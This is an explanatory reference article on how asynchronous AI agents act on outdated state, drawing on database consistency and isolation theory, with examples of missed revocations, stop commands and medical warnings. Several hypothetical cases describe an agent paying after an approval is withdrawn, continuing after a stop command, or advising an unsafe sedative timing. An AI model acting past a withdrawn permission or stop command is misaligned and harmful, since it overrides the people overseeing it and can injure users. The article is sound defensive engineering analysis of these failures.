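# Safety failures from stale internal state in asynchronous AI agents

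## What an asynchronous agent is and how its information goes out of date

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. It reads messages and files, calls tools such as a web search or a booking service, and keeps notes for later. Many agents now do several of these things at once, which makes them faster. An agent is asynchronous if it can answer or act before all of its thinking, memory updates and checks have finished. This can cause a safety failure in which the agent receives a new message without error but bases its next sentence or action on the situation before the message arrived. The message might be a user correcting a date, a manager withdrawing an approval, or an operator sending a stop command.

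Designers of databases, file systems and computer networks have dealt with the same problem for decades, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents.

### Responders and deliberators

The simplest agent runs in a cycle of reading, thinking and answering. Agents with tools often follow a longer version called ReAct, which *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes as alternating between reasoning and tool calls, with the result of each call used in the next piece of reasoning. Only one step happens at a time, so the user waits while the model works, and each answer comes after the reasoning it depends on.

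An asynchronous design divides the work between a fast *responder*, which speaks to the user or issues actions, and a slow *deliberator*, which reasons, plans, calls tools or updates the agent's beliefs (its stored record of how things stand) in the background. The voice system in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) works this way. It listens and speaks at the same time, hands harder questions to a larger model, and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. OpenAI's earlier Advanced Voice Mode had to wait until the user stopped speaking. Talker-Reasoner, a research design with its own section below, splits a text agent the same way.

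Builders accept the complication of asynchronous agents mainly to avoid delay. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) varied how many tokens (word fragments) two Qwen3 models could use for reasoning in each turn of a simulated medical conversation. Accuracy peaked at around 400 tokens, which added a delay of about four seconds after every message. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) lists the usual thresholds: a reply within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within about one second preserves the flow of thought, a pause of about four seconds can disrupt a dialogue, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. These thresholds vary with the task, users' expectations and whether the system shows that it is busy, so a four-second wait matters less in some products than in others.

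Tools make the wait longer and harder to predict. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that GPT-Live keeps audio on its own path and puts tool calls behind an asynchronous boundary, so a slow tool delays its own result but cannot stall the speech. People also add details, interrupt and change their minds while a computer is busy, and a design that can listen only between turns handles this badly.

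Robotics and classical AI have long combined a quick reactive layer with a slower planning layer, and the two must be coordinated. According to Nowaczyk, these hybrids usually fail because of faults between the layers, such as unclear authority or missing handover rules, rather than faults within a single layer.

### Read, generate, commit

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models agents that share a data store and divides each operation into three phases. In the read phase, the agent reads the values it will rely on and the list of tools available to it. In the generation phase, the model takes seconds to minutes to compute what to write or which tool to call. In the write phase, the result takes effect.

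An *effect* is an output or action that others can observe, such as a spoken sentence, a sent email or a payment. The *commit* is the moment after which nobody can withhold the effect. The *staleness window* is the time between the agent's last read of a fact and the commit of an effect that depends on that fact.

Khan's example is a travel booking. A flight agent reads "14 June" from a shared trip record and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. During those seconds the user, working through another agent, moves the trip to 21 June. The flight agent then books 14 June. Every component has worked as its designers intended, and the booking is still wrong. Khan constructed this case from a published design and did not find it in the logs of a live product, but the timing is easy to state in general. If the agent reads at time *t*(read), the fact changes at *t*(update) and the effect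 commits at *t*(commit), the agent is exposed whenever

*t*(read) < *t*(update) < *t*(commit)

and nothing makes it look again in between.

A voice agent commits to a spoken answer word by word, as the loudspeaker plays it. The survey *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for an earlier point, when a provisional interpretation of speech enters stored memory, a plan or a request that is ready to run. After that point, other components may already depend on the interpretation, although it may still be possible to stop the effect itself.

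### Four places where information goes stale

An agent's memory may lag behind what a user has told it. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in one chat and a minute later asks for a recipe in another. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes two ways to save such a fact. The agent can write it to memory before replying, which delays the reply, or a background task can write it later. The background task avoids the delay, but if it runs too rarely, other conversations continue without the new information.

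A message may also sit in a queue outside the process that needs it, as GitHub documents for its Copilot SDK, a kit for building coding agents. A correction sent in "immediate" mode enters the conversation just before the next call to the language model. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, that call finishes first. By default, the correction waits until the whole turn ends. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, offers similar choices, plus an interrupt mode that aborts the current run.

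Often the agent works from a local copy of something that another system owns, such as a cached permission, a saved web page or a private set of notes. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) points out that separate memories diverge unless someone synchronizes them, while agents that share a memory can overwrite each other's data or read old versions. A lagging copy is worse than the inequality above suggests, because the agent will miss even a change made before the read if the copy does not yet include it.

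Plans can also go out of date, even when the facts they depend on are current. Suppose a user moves an appointment from Friday to Thursday. The agent records "Thursday", but a background search that began under the old request returns a list of free Friday slots. OpenAI's GPT-Live documentation advises developers to give each changed request a revision label so that the application can discard results for the outdated one. Because a correction can pass through the queue and update memory without changing the plan, the software has to track which conclusions depend on the corrected fact.

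### Safety-relevant updates

Most changes are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to promote a data snapshot, which means putting a saved copy of some data into use. The agent has seen that the snapshot passed validation and has version number 17. An audit entry could then raise the version to 18 without making the snapshot any less fit for use, but a failed validation would also raise it to 18 and make the promotion unsafe.

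Their formal test is a condition *P*(*u*, *s*) on an action *u* and the true state *s*. It holds when the action's practical preconditions are met, policy allows it, the data are intact and the effect has not already happened. A change invalidates the action if *P* is false afterwards. *Safety-relevant update* has a slightly wider meaning here: new information that should forbid or change an output or action, speech included. The main kinds are:

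- a warning, as when a background search finds that two medicines interact badly while the responder is recommending both;
- a changed constraint, such as a lower spending limit;
- a correction to a name, date, amount or address;
- a stop command;
- a revoked permission, for instance a manager's withdrawn approval for a payment;
- a removed tool that the agent's plan still includes;
- a changed file or policy, such as a shorter refund period.

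A guard that treats every change as relevant to safety can block many safe actions. In tests on the database PostgreSQL, Zheng and colleagues ran 1,600 scripted trials per method in which the intervening change was harmless. A guard that refused to act whenever the version number had changed blocked 80 percent of them. A guard that rechecked the relevant conditions blocked none, and it let through no unsafe writes on the hazards those conditions covered. But it could protect only against conditions that somebody had written down, and it failed to stop any of five further hazards outside its list.

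### Missing an update and disobeying it

When an agent keeps deleting files after a stop command, we can't tell from the deleted files alone whether it *missed* the command or *disobeyed* it. The agent missed the command if it did not reach the process that was deleting the files, and disobeyed if the command was in the model's input and the model continued anyway.

Undelivered instructions and ignored instructions need different remedies. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully doesn't help when an instruction is still waiting in a queue. The system then needs faster delivery, fresher reads and a way to cancel work already under way. Faster delivery won't fix a model that ignores an instruction it has received. If a model overlooks an instruction buried in a long input, the remedies resemble those for disobedience, because the instruction was delivered.

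To tell the two apart, an investigator needs a record of what the acting process had in its input when it made its decision, not just the time a server received the message. OpenAI similarly tells developers that when an application adds an instruction to a live GPT-Live conversation, the acknowledgment reflects an estimate of when the text enters the model's context and doesn't guarantee what the model will then say. The instruction also doesn't stop background work. A user could therefore hear the voice drop the subject of a booking while the backend completes it, because the message reached the responder but not the deliberator. For this reason, Xu and colleagues treat stopping speech and canceling a prepared action as separate control decisions. They add that where one model does everything, an outside observer may be unable to distinguish a decision that never happened from one that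 went wrong.

A *commit-time check* works against both problems. It tests whether the facts and permissions behind an action still hold, in the same indivisible step that carries out the action. For example, a payment service that refuses every payment without a current approval will block a payment whose approval was withdrawn, whether the model missed the withdrawal or ignored it. The check needs a condition that a computer can test, which is easy to define for an approval but hard for a request to speak more carefully to a distressed user.

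### Six ideas from databases and operating systems

A *stale read* returns a value that was once correct and no longer is. Stale reads are common in systems that keep *replicas*, copies of the same data on different machines. For example, if a family shares a calendar across two phones and one is offline, it may still show a dinner that was canceled on the other. Terry (2013), in *Replicated Data Consistency Explained Through Baseball*, imagines a game in which the visitors trail the home team 2–5. If each team's number may come from any replica, a reader can get any of 18 scores, including 2–0 to the visitors, although the home team never trailed. Designers accept this because a nearby copy can be up to a hundred times quicker to reach than a distant one. The next section covers consistency models, the rules about how far behind a read may fall.

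A *version number* goes up each time somebody changes a record. A lawyer who has marked up draft 17 of a contract and finds draft 18 in the shared folder knows that the contract has changed, but not whether the change matters.

A *lock* keeps other processes away from a record until the process holding the lock has finished. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, list three drawbacks: the overhead of managing locks, even for processes that only read; the danger of deadlock, where two processes each wait for the other; and the queues that form for heavily used records. They also argue that locks are often unnecessary. If two processes each pick one of *n* records at random, they conflict only about once in *n* transactions.

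A *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) failure happens when someone checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed. For example, a driver might check the mirror, adjust the radio, and then change lanes without checking again. To reduce such failures in agents, *Mind the Gap* (2025) used GPT-4o to examine every ordered pair of tools and label those that could form a risky check-then-use sequence. Software can then halt such a sequence, or replace the pair with a single fused tool that makes both calls without a pause for reasoning between them.

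*Optimistic concurrency control* lets transactions proceed without locks. Each one checks for conflicts just before committing and starts again if it finds any. A theater website works much like this if it lets a customer choose a seat and fill in a form, and confirms only at payment that the seat is still free. In Kung and Robinson's version, a transaction reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies. A validation step then compares what it read with what others have written in the meantime, and the changes become public only if the two do not conflict. A transaction that repeatedly fails validation gets exclusive access and runs to completion. Kung and Robinson also require validation before the system returns the answer to a query, since a wrong answer is harmful even when no record changes. This rule is demanding for an agent that talks to users, because the agent would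 have to validate its information before making a statement, as it would before making a payment.

### Why agents differ from ordinary software

Generation takes far longer than the operations these methods were developed for. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a database write that rechecked its own conditions took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, while a model may reason for seconds or minutes before attempting the write. The check is therefore quick, but a failed check can waste a lot of work. Holding a lock throughout generation also adds overhead. Khan found that locking raised token use by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A method that validated before committing added about 8 percent on one workload and no clear overhead on the others, which favors this optimistic approach where conflicts are rare.

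A model's output is also hard to predict. A model that retries a task may produce a different plan, whereas a database that retries a transaction runs the same code again. Khan's proofs assume that generation is deterministic, which Khan concedes is not true of deployed models. An agent that had seen the new date might still have written the same request, so a stale read does not always explain a bad action. Unpredictability can also weaken safeguards. When Zheng and colleagues asked small models to state the version number they had read, Phi-4-mini gave a different number in 43.7 percent of its proposals. A guard that relied on the model's number let unsafe writes through in 14.7 percent of that model's cases. When the surrounding software recorded the number instead, no unsafe writes got through.

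Finally, many of an agent's actions cannot be undone. Kung and Robinson's method could restart a failed transaction because its changes had been made only to private copies. An agent can similarly keep an email as a draft until the last check, but it cannot undo the email once it is sent. Spoken advice about a medicine dose is even harder to take back, because the listener may act on it before hearing the correction. The last check also depends on whoever owns the data. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate web browsers, traces their TOCTOU failures to web pages having no operation that checks and acts in one indivisible step. The page's scripts, timers and network traffic keep changing it while the model reasons, and the click lands on whatever is there by then. Checking again just before the click shortens the staleness window but does not eliminate it.

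## Sorting missed updates by the consistency guarantee they break

An agent can miss an update in several ways, and each needs a different repair. In computer science, a *consistency model* is a rule stating which earlier writes a read must reflect and in what order readers may see writes. *Isolation* is the degree to which an operation of several steps is protected from changes others make while it runs. An agent needs consistency when it looks something up, and isolation from then until it acts.

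In 2026, Yu and colleagues noted that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents, and Khan formalized four ways such sharing goes wrong. The basic definitions of consistency are much older and come from work on processors, replicated files and databases.

### How up to date a single read must be

Suppose a company keeps a record of whether its agent may pay a particular invoice, and stores copies of that record on several machines. A manager writes to the record from a phone, and the agent reads it. Each read or write takes a little time, so it has a start and an end.

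The strictest common guarantee is *linearizability*, which Herlihy and Wing (1990) defined in *Linearizability*. Every operation must appear to happen at a single instant between its start and its end. More formally, take a history of overlapping operations and either complete or drop the unfinished ones. The history is linearizable if some one-at-a-time ordering of the rest meets two conditions:

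- Every process gets the results it would have got under that ordering, and those results are legal for the kind of object. A simple record, for example, must return the last value written.
- Whenever one operation ended before another started, the ordering keeps them in that sequence.

The condition on sequence protects a revocation. If the manager withdraws the approval and the phone confirms this at 10:00:05, any read that starts later, on any machine, must return "withdrawn". A read that overlaps the withdrawal may still return "approved", so the protection isn't certain until the write finishes, which is some time after the manager presses the button.

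*Sequential consistency* drops the requirement that the order of operations match real time. In *How to Make a Multiprocessor Computer That Correctly Executes Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1979) required only that the result match some single ordering of all processors' operations that keeps each processor's own operations in program order. He was concerned with memory caches, where programs that coordinate with each other assume they are reading the same word in memory, but each processor reads its own copy.

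In Lamport's example, which applies well to agents, two programs each set a flag and then read the other's flag. Before sending an email, an agent sets a "sending" flag and then reads the "stop" flag. A stop button sets "stop" and then reads "sending". If "sending" is clear, the button displays a message that nothing will go out. Under sequential consistency, one of the two writes comes first in the common order, so at least one side reads the other's flag as set. If both sides read outdated copies, both find the other's flag clear, so the agent sends the email and the button displays a false assurance.

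Even so, a sequentially consistent agent may use a copy that is an hour old, as long as all its reads come before the manager's withdrawal in the common order.

*Causal consistency* requires even less. It builds on the relation "happened before" from Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). One operation happened before another if the same process did them in that order, if the later one read what the earlier one wrote, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Any process that sees a write must also see the writes that happened before it. Suppose a lawyer writes a note saying "sign only after clause 9 is gone", and an assistant reads it and writes "contract ready, see note". An agent that can see the assistant's message can also see the lawyer's note, but no memory system can guarantee that the agent will open it.

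*Eventual consistency* guarantees that all copies will match at some point after changes stop. It sets no deadline, so the guarantee still holds if an agent learns of a stop command after finishing the task.

*Bounded staleness* adds the deadline. In the time-based version, a write that ends at time *t* must be visible to every read that starts at *t* + Δ or later. Other versions count writes and let a read return any of the latest *K* values. Counting is a poor fit for safety because, even with *K* = 2, a reader may miss the most recent write, which may be the revocation, until there is another write.

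### What one session can rely on

Terry, Demers and colleagues (1994), in *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data*, looked for something cheaper than linearizability. They were designing storage for mobile computers that connect to one server now and another later. A *session* is the sequence of reads and writes an application performs, and they defined four guarantees for it:

- *Read your writes*: a read reflects every earlier write in the same session. Users of the Grapevine system who had just changed their password sometimes got the reply "invalid password", because the login went to a server that the change had not reached.
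- *Monotonic reads*: each read reflects at least the writes that earlier reads in the session reflected. Without this, a meeting can appear in a calendar and then vanish when the display refreshes from another server.
- *Writes follow reads*: on every server, a write comes after the writes whose effects its author had already seen. A reply on a bulletin board then never arrives before the post it answers.
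- *Monotonic writes*: every server applies a session's writes in the order the session made them, so version 6 of a file cannot overwrite version 7.

To enforce these guarantees, a session manager keeps one list of the writes the session has made and another of the writes reflected in its reads. Before a read, it checks that the chosen server has all the writes the requested guarantee requires. If not, it tries other servers, and if none has them, it reports that it cannot meet the guarantee. An agent could similarly hold its reply until its copy of memory includes the user's latest message, or tell the user that its copy is not yet up to date.

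Terry and colleagues left open whether several programs can share a session, which matters for asynchronous agents. A user may give a warning to the responder, which passes it to the deliberator to save. If the software treats the responder and deliberator as separate sessions, each can read all its own writes while the user's warning goes missing. The password example needed a session that lasted as long as the account, across logouts and restarts. For the same reason, a user's session with an agent has to include every process that receives the user's messages or answers the user on the agent's behalf.

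These guarantees do not cover changes made by someone else. Jepsen's *Read Your Writes*, a reference page, notes that after one process completes a write, another process need not see it. Jepsen's *Monotonic Reads* describes the same limit for monotonic reads. An agent can even have monotonic reads because it receives nothing new. *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* explains that servers can keep reads monotonic by withholding each write until all of them have it. The agent then never sees an older state after a newer one, but it also cannot see a revocation until the slowest server has received it.

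### How the guarantees fit together

Viotti and Vukolić (2015), in *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems*, compared more than 50 consistency models by writing them in the same notation. It uses four relations between operations:

- *so*, session order: *a* came before *b* in the same session.
- *rb*, returns before: *a* ended before *b* started, in any session.
- *vis*, visibility: the process doing *b* can see the effect of *a*.
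- *ar*, arbitration: the order the system settles on for all operations, including conflicting writes.

In every model below, a read returns the last write visible to it in the order *ar*. The symbol ⊆ means that every pair in the relation on the left is also in the relation on the right, and ⁺ extends a relation to include pairs connected by a chain of any length.

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
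| Read your writes | *so*, from a write to a read, ⊆ *vis* |
| Monotonic reads | *vis* followed by *so*, from a read to a read, ⊆ *vis* |
| Monotonic writes | *so*, from a write to a write, ⊆ *ar* |
| Writes follow reads | *vis* followed by *so*, from a read to a write, ⊆ *ar* |
| Causal consistency | (*so* ∪ *vis*)⁺ ⊆ *vis* and (*so* ∪ *vis*)⁺ ⊆ *ar* |
| Sequential consistency | *vis* = *ar*, and *so* ⊆ *vis* |
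| Linearizability | *vis* = *ar*, and *rb* ⊆ *ar* |

(The equation *vis* = *ar* leaves aside operations that never return.)

The ranking follows from the conditions. Linearizability implies sequential consistency because *so* is part of *rb*. Sequential consistency implies causal consistency because its single order contains every chain of *so* and *vis*. Causal consistency implies all four session guarantees.

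An agent can easily miss a revocation made in another app because only *rb* relates operations in different sessions by clock time, and in the table only linearizability uses it. All the other rows allow an agent to read "approved" after the manager's phone has confirmed the withdrawal. Causal consistency, as defined here, even permits an agent never to see another session's writes, because an agent that sees no outside writes has no outside dependencies to respect. Bounded staleness partly addresses this by setting a time limit, and designers can combine it with causal or sequential consistency.

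Linearizability also has the practical advantage of being *local*, as Herlihy and Wing proved. If the approval record and the calendar are each linearizable, the two together are as well. Sequential consistency isn't local, so connecting two sequentially consistent stores may produce a system that isn't sequentially consistent.

### Protecting a series of steps

Everything so far concerns single reads and writes, but an agent usually reads several facts, thinks, and then changes something. Databases group such steps into a *transaction*. The ideal is *serializability*, which means the result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order.

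Many databases provide a weaker guarantee. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined *snapshot isolation*, in which a transaction reads the data as committed when the transaction began. It may commit only if no other transaction has since committed a change to an item that it also changed. This rule, called first-committer-wins, prevents *lost updates*. Without it, two agents might both read a balance of 100, add 20 and 30 respectively, and leave a balance of 130 instead of 150.

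Snapshots also prevent *read skew*, in which a transaction reads one item before a change and a related item after it. Suppose a user changes a trip from Oslo on a $400 budget to Tokyo on a $1,500 budget. An agent that reads "Oslo" before the change and "$1,500" after it may book a luxury hotel in Oslo, although both values were correct when it read them. An agent that combines evidence gathered at different times runs the same risk.

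But snapshot isolation allows *write skew*. Berenson and colleagues describe a bank that lets one account go negative as long as the customer's combined balance does not. Suppose two accounts hold $50 each. Two agents both see a total of $100, and each withdraws $90 from a different account. Either withdrawal alone would leave a combined balance of $10, but together they leave the customer $80 in debt. First-committer-wins doesn't prevent this because the agents changed different records. Berenson and colleagues trace the problem to the reads happening at one instant and the writes at another.

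A related problem is the *phantom*, a new record that would have matched an earlier search. In their example, a set of tasks must not total more than eight hours. Two transactions each read a total of seven hours and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Neither transaction changed any record that the other had read.

Builders may not know which isolation level they have. According to *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012), people who requested serializable transactions in PostgreSQL used to get snapshot isolation, and Oracle's database still worked that way at the time. The anomalies that snapshot isolation allows typically show up as silent data corruption, so no error message would alert an agent.

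### Hazards and the guarantees that address them

The table below pairs each kind of missed update with a guarantee that would rule it out. The guarantees come from the papers above, but the pairing and most of the examples are original to this reference.

| What goes wrong | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The next reply ignores the user's own warning | A user mentions a nut allergy and the next recipe contains almonds | Read your writes |
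| A rule the agent has acknowledged disappears | The agent confirms "no calls after 8 p.m.", then loads an older copy of its memory and calls at 9 | Monotonic reads |
| A result arrives without its condition | The agent sees "contract ready" but not "only after clause 9 is gone" | Causal consistency |
| The agent misses a revocation made in another app | A manager withdraws approval by phone, and a minute later the agent reads "approved" | Linearizability; bounded staleness limits the delay |
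| A fact changes between read and commit | The trip moves from 14 to 21 June while the agent is drafting the booking | Isolation that keeps the agent's reads valid until commit |
| The agent combines facts that were never true together | It reads the old destination and the new budget | Reads from a single snapshot |
| Two permitted actions break a rule together | Two agents each withdraw $90 from a joint total of $100 | Serializability |
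| Effects land in the wrong order | The agent sends "use exit A", then "use exit B instead", and the sign ends up showing exit A | Monotonic writes for one sender; a common order for several |

One incident can fall under several rows. If a manager removes a colleague from a folder and then adds a confidential file, a system that uses the old member list to decide who can open the new file breaks both causal and real-time order. Access control specialists call this the new enemy problem.

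The guarantees also apply only to what reaches the memory. Suppose a background process summarizes a long conversation and leaves out the rule about evening calls. The summary is the newest version, so an agent that reads it has a consistent view but doesn't see the rule. Terry and colleagues made a similar reservation about read your writes, since a later write from outside the session may replace the value the user wrote. A store can order its own records, but not emails or announcements that have already left it, so the service that delivers those has to enforce their order.

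### Why revocations are harder than grants

Missing a revocation is usually more dangerous than missing a new permission. An agent that hasn't heard about a revocation goes ahead and may do harm, while one that hasn't heard about a new permission waits or asks again, which usually only causes a delay. Delays can also be harmful, as when an outdated refusal keeps an emergency doctor out of a patient's record, but such cases are rare enough that refusing when unsure is a sensible default for most actions.

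There is also a logical difference, which the *CALM theorem* describes. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program *P* monotonic if more input never removes any of its output:

if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*)

Under the theorem, a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Machines coordinate when they exchange messages to agree on something, beyond sharing the data itself, and they often have to wait for each other's answers.

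Hellerstein and Alvaro compare two tasks. In the first, machines look for a deadlock, a ring of transactions that all wait for each other. A machine that finds such a ring can report it immediately, since further information can reveal more rings but can't undo this one. In the second, machines look for objects in memory to delete because nothing refers to them any longer. A machine that finds no reference to an object can't safely delete it until it has checked the other machines, because one of them may hold a reference.

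"Somebody has told the agent to stop" is like the deadlock, because the agent can halt as soon as any of its processes sees a stop command, without consulting the rest. To continue safely, the agent needs to know that nobody has told it to stop, which is like the unused object because it requires knowing that no stop command exists anywhere. A revocable permission combines both kinds of statement, since it holds if there is an approval and no withdrawal.

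Changing how data is stored doesn't remove this difficulty. Amazon's designers made shopping carts work without coordination by keeping two sets that only grow, one of added items and one of deleted items. All copies of the cart then end up the same, whatever order the requests arrive in. But a copy that processed checkout early would still lose any changes that hadn't reached it. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a fix in which the customer's device attaches a *manifest* to the checkout, a list of all the changes the customer made before it, and each server waits until it has processed them all. An agent's memory could likewise record approvals and withdrawals in two growing sets, and a user's "send it now" could carry a list of the user's earlier messages. The agent would then wait for a delayed correction from the user, but not for a manager's withdrawal, because the user's device has no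 record of the manager's messages.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to outputs that nobody can take back because the outside world may already have acted on them. In its example of an election with three voters, once each candidate has one vote, an official can safely announce "no majority yet", since any later result builds on that statement. But the official has to close the polls before announcing "no majority" as the final result, because the third ballot could contradict it. Hellerstein calls closing the polls a *commitment*, an irrevocable decision that rules out some of the remaining possibilities. Mechanisms such as locks can enforce commitments.

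A payment needs the same kind of commitment. At some point the system must decide that any withdrawal still to come is too late for this payment. Hellerstein gives two ways to avoid conflicting decisions: the participants can coordinate before one of them decides, or the system can let only one participant decide. For an agent, the second option could be a single service that both accepts withdrawals and releases payments.

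Coordination can be slow: Hellerstein and Alvaro cite fast data stores that spend up to 90 percent of their time waiting for it. For an agent that already spends seconds on each action, one more quick check adds little to the wait, but an agent that can't reach the deciding service has to stop or take a risk. Hellerstein and Alvaro suggest that some businesses should compensate customers for errors instead of coordinating, as when a shop sells an item it has run out of and sends an apology with a coupon. This suits a shop, but compensation can't undo the harm from a wrong dose of medicine.

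### A 12-second payment

Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice, and the approval record is linearizable.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The agent reads "approved, version 4" |
| 0.0–9.5 s | The model reasons and drafts the payment |
| 6.0 s | The manager taps "withdraw approval" |
| 6.2 s | The phone confirms; the record now reads "withdrawn, version 5" |
| 9.5–12.0 s | The payment waits behind another tool call |
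| 12.0 s | The bank accepts the payment |

The memory worked correctly throughout. Any read that started after 6.2 seconds would have returned "withdrawn", but the agent did not read again. Its staleness window was 12 seconds.

How often this happens depends on how often the record changes. If changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the number that fall within a window of length *W* follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*W*. The chance of none is exp(−λ*W*), so the chance of at least one is

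1 − exp(−λ*W*)

With one change every ten minutes and a 12-second window, λ*W* is 12/600 = 0.02, so the chance is about 2 percent. The same formula can be used to compare designs at that rate. A slow copy adds its delay to the window.

| Design | Exposed time | Chance of missing a change |
|---|---|---|
| Read an up-to-date record at the start | 12 s | 2.0% |
| Read a copy that is up to 5 s behind | up to 17 s | up to 2.8% |
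| Read the same slow copy again 0.2 s before paying | up to 5.2 s | up to 0.9% |
| Read the up-to-date record again 0.2 s before paying | 0.2 s | 0.03% |
| Check the record in the same step as the payment | 0 s | 0% |

An agent that makes 50 such payments a day, one after another, is exposed for a total of 600 seconds, and the chance of at least one change in that time is 63 percent. But λ should include only changes that matter. If those are withdrawals, and one change in 20 is a withdrawal, the chance per payment falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent.

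The assumption of random arrival is the weakest part of the calculation, because people often object to an action when they notice it happening. For example, an agent announces "I'm paying the invoice now", and the user says "wait, not that one". Such objections come mostly within the window. Suppose users object to one announced payment in 20, and four out of five of these objections arrive during the 12 seconds. The chance of a missed objection is then 4 percent. With the random changes included, the chance of missing an update is 1 − 0.96 × exp(−0.02), or about 5.9 percent, roughly three times the first estimate.

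It makes more sense to announce the payment earlier and check for a reply before committing than to pay without an announcement. An agent that paid unannounced would miss fewer objections, but only because users wouldn't know to object. Withdrawals can also cluster for other reasons. A manager who sees one strange payment may cancel several approvals at once, while the agent is working through the same batch.

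### Why consistent memory is not enough

A linearizable database would not have stopped the payment, because linearizability only governs what a read returns and the agent did not read again.

Even serializability may not help. Take the trip that moves from 14 to 21 June, and call the agent's transaction 1 and the user's transaction 2. In the notation of Berenson and colleagues, where *r* is a read, *w* a write and *c* a commit, the events are:

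r1[date = 14 June], w2[date = 21 June], c2, w1[booking = 14 June], c1

The only conflict is over the date, which the agent read before the user changed it. The result is therefore the same as if the agent had finished booking before the user changed the date. Because that is a valid one-at-a-time order, the history is serializable, even though the user's change was complete before the booking took effect. First-committer-wins would also allow it, because one transaction wrote the date and the other wrote the booking.

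Berenson and colleagues recommend a stricter rule that does exclude it. Under their broad reading of the *fuzzy read*, nobody may change an item that a transaction has read until that transaction ends. A lock can enforce this by making the user wait, which is a bad idea if the user is trying to stop the agent. The alternative is optimistic concurrency control, which lets the user's change through and validates the agent's reads at commit. Khan similarly concludes that giving an agent's model a snapshot doesn't prevent outdated output unless the system also ensures that the values the agent read haven't changed.

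The check has to cover everything the action depends on, not just the record the agent is about to change. In the bank example, each agent would have had to check the other account too. The check must also cover records the agent looked for and didn't find. If an agent searched a "do not contact" list and found no entry for a customer, the system has no version number to compare later and has to repeat the search.

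The service that releases the money has to perform the commit-time check, because the agent's own database can't include a bank or an airline in its transactions. The agent can send the version number it relied on, such as "approval, version 4", so the service can refuse the payment if the record has reached version 5 and the approval no longer holds.

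## Talker-Reasoner: a conversational agent that answers from an older belief

In the invoice example, the agent read an approval once and did not check it again. A conversational agent can reread its memory before every reply and still answer from outdated information, because the process that updates the memory may be slower than the conversation.

*Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is an early and explicit description of such an agent. Its fast responder is the *Talker* and its slow deliberator is the *Reasoner*, a split that follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking.

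### How the belief reaches the Talker

The Talker and the Reasoner communicate mainly through memory. After each user message, the Reasoner takes a variable number of steps, then stores an updated *belief* about the user. In the paper's sleep-coaching agent, the belief was a structured record with fields for the user's sleep concern, goals, habits, barriers and sleep environment.

When the next message arrives, two equations describe the Talker's reply:

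*u*(*t*+1) ~ Talker(*u* | *c*(*t*+1), *I*(· | *b*(mem)); Φ)

*c*(*t*+1) = Concat(*ô*(*t*+1), *b*(mem), *H*(mem))

In the first equation, the Talker, a language model with parameters Φ, generates the reply *u* from its context *c* and a set of instructions *I*. The second equation defines *c* as the user's latest message *ô*, the belief *b*(mem) currently in memory, and the conversation history *H*(mem), joined into one text. The instructions may also depend on the stored belief. The sleep coach, for example, had separate instructions for understanding the problem, setting goals and giving a plan. An outdated belief can therefore give the Talker both old information and the wrong instructions.

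Neither equation requires the stored belief to reflect the user's latest message. Christakopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that the Talker may have "a delayed view of the world". They still expect its replies to remain coherent, because its input includes the latest message and the earlier conversation, but a coherent reply can be unsafe.

The Reasoner can't start on a message until it arrives, so the belief is at least one message behind unless the Talker waits or the Reasoner happens to finish first. When a new warning arrives, the Talker then has its words but not what the Reasoner would infer from them, the results of any lookup, the revised plan, or the instructions that go with it. Read-your-writes consistency holds for the conversation history but not for the belief.

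### A new sedative

Suppose a user's fourth message to a sleep coach mentions a new sedative. Each version of the agent's belief is numbered by the last user message it covers. Version 3 records that the user lies awake for hours, drives to work at 5:30 a.m. and has agreed to stay up until midnight this week. The conversation is in the goal-setting phase, and the Talker is instructed to encourage the agreed goals. The Reasoner takes 20 seconds to process message 4 because it looks up the sedative, and it finds a warning not to drive for eight hours after a dose.

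| Time | What the user writes | Belief in force | What the Talker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Message 4: a doctor has prescribed a sedative | Version 3: midnight bedtime, no medicine | Hopes it helps, and asks whether the user is managing to stay up |
| 12 s | Message 5: asks whether to take the pill at midnight | Version 3 | Agrees, because midnight is the new bedtime |
| 20 s | Nothing | Version 4: sedative, no driving for eight hours, midnight goal withdrawn | Nothing |
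| 30 s | Message 6: thanks the agent | Version 4 | Withdraws the advice and tells the user to ask a pharmacist about timing |

The Talker had the word "sedative" in its context from the start. The early drive was there too, so a strong model might have connected the two by itself. But the Talker didn't have the eight-hour warning, and its instructions still favored midnight.

The correction at 30 seconds came only because the user happened to write again. The Talker speaks in reply to the user, so if the user had closed the app after the bad advice, version 4 would have stayed in memory unread. Version 4 also covers only message 4, so the Talker had to find its advice about midnight in the history to know that it needed to take it back.

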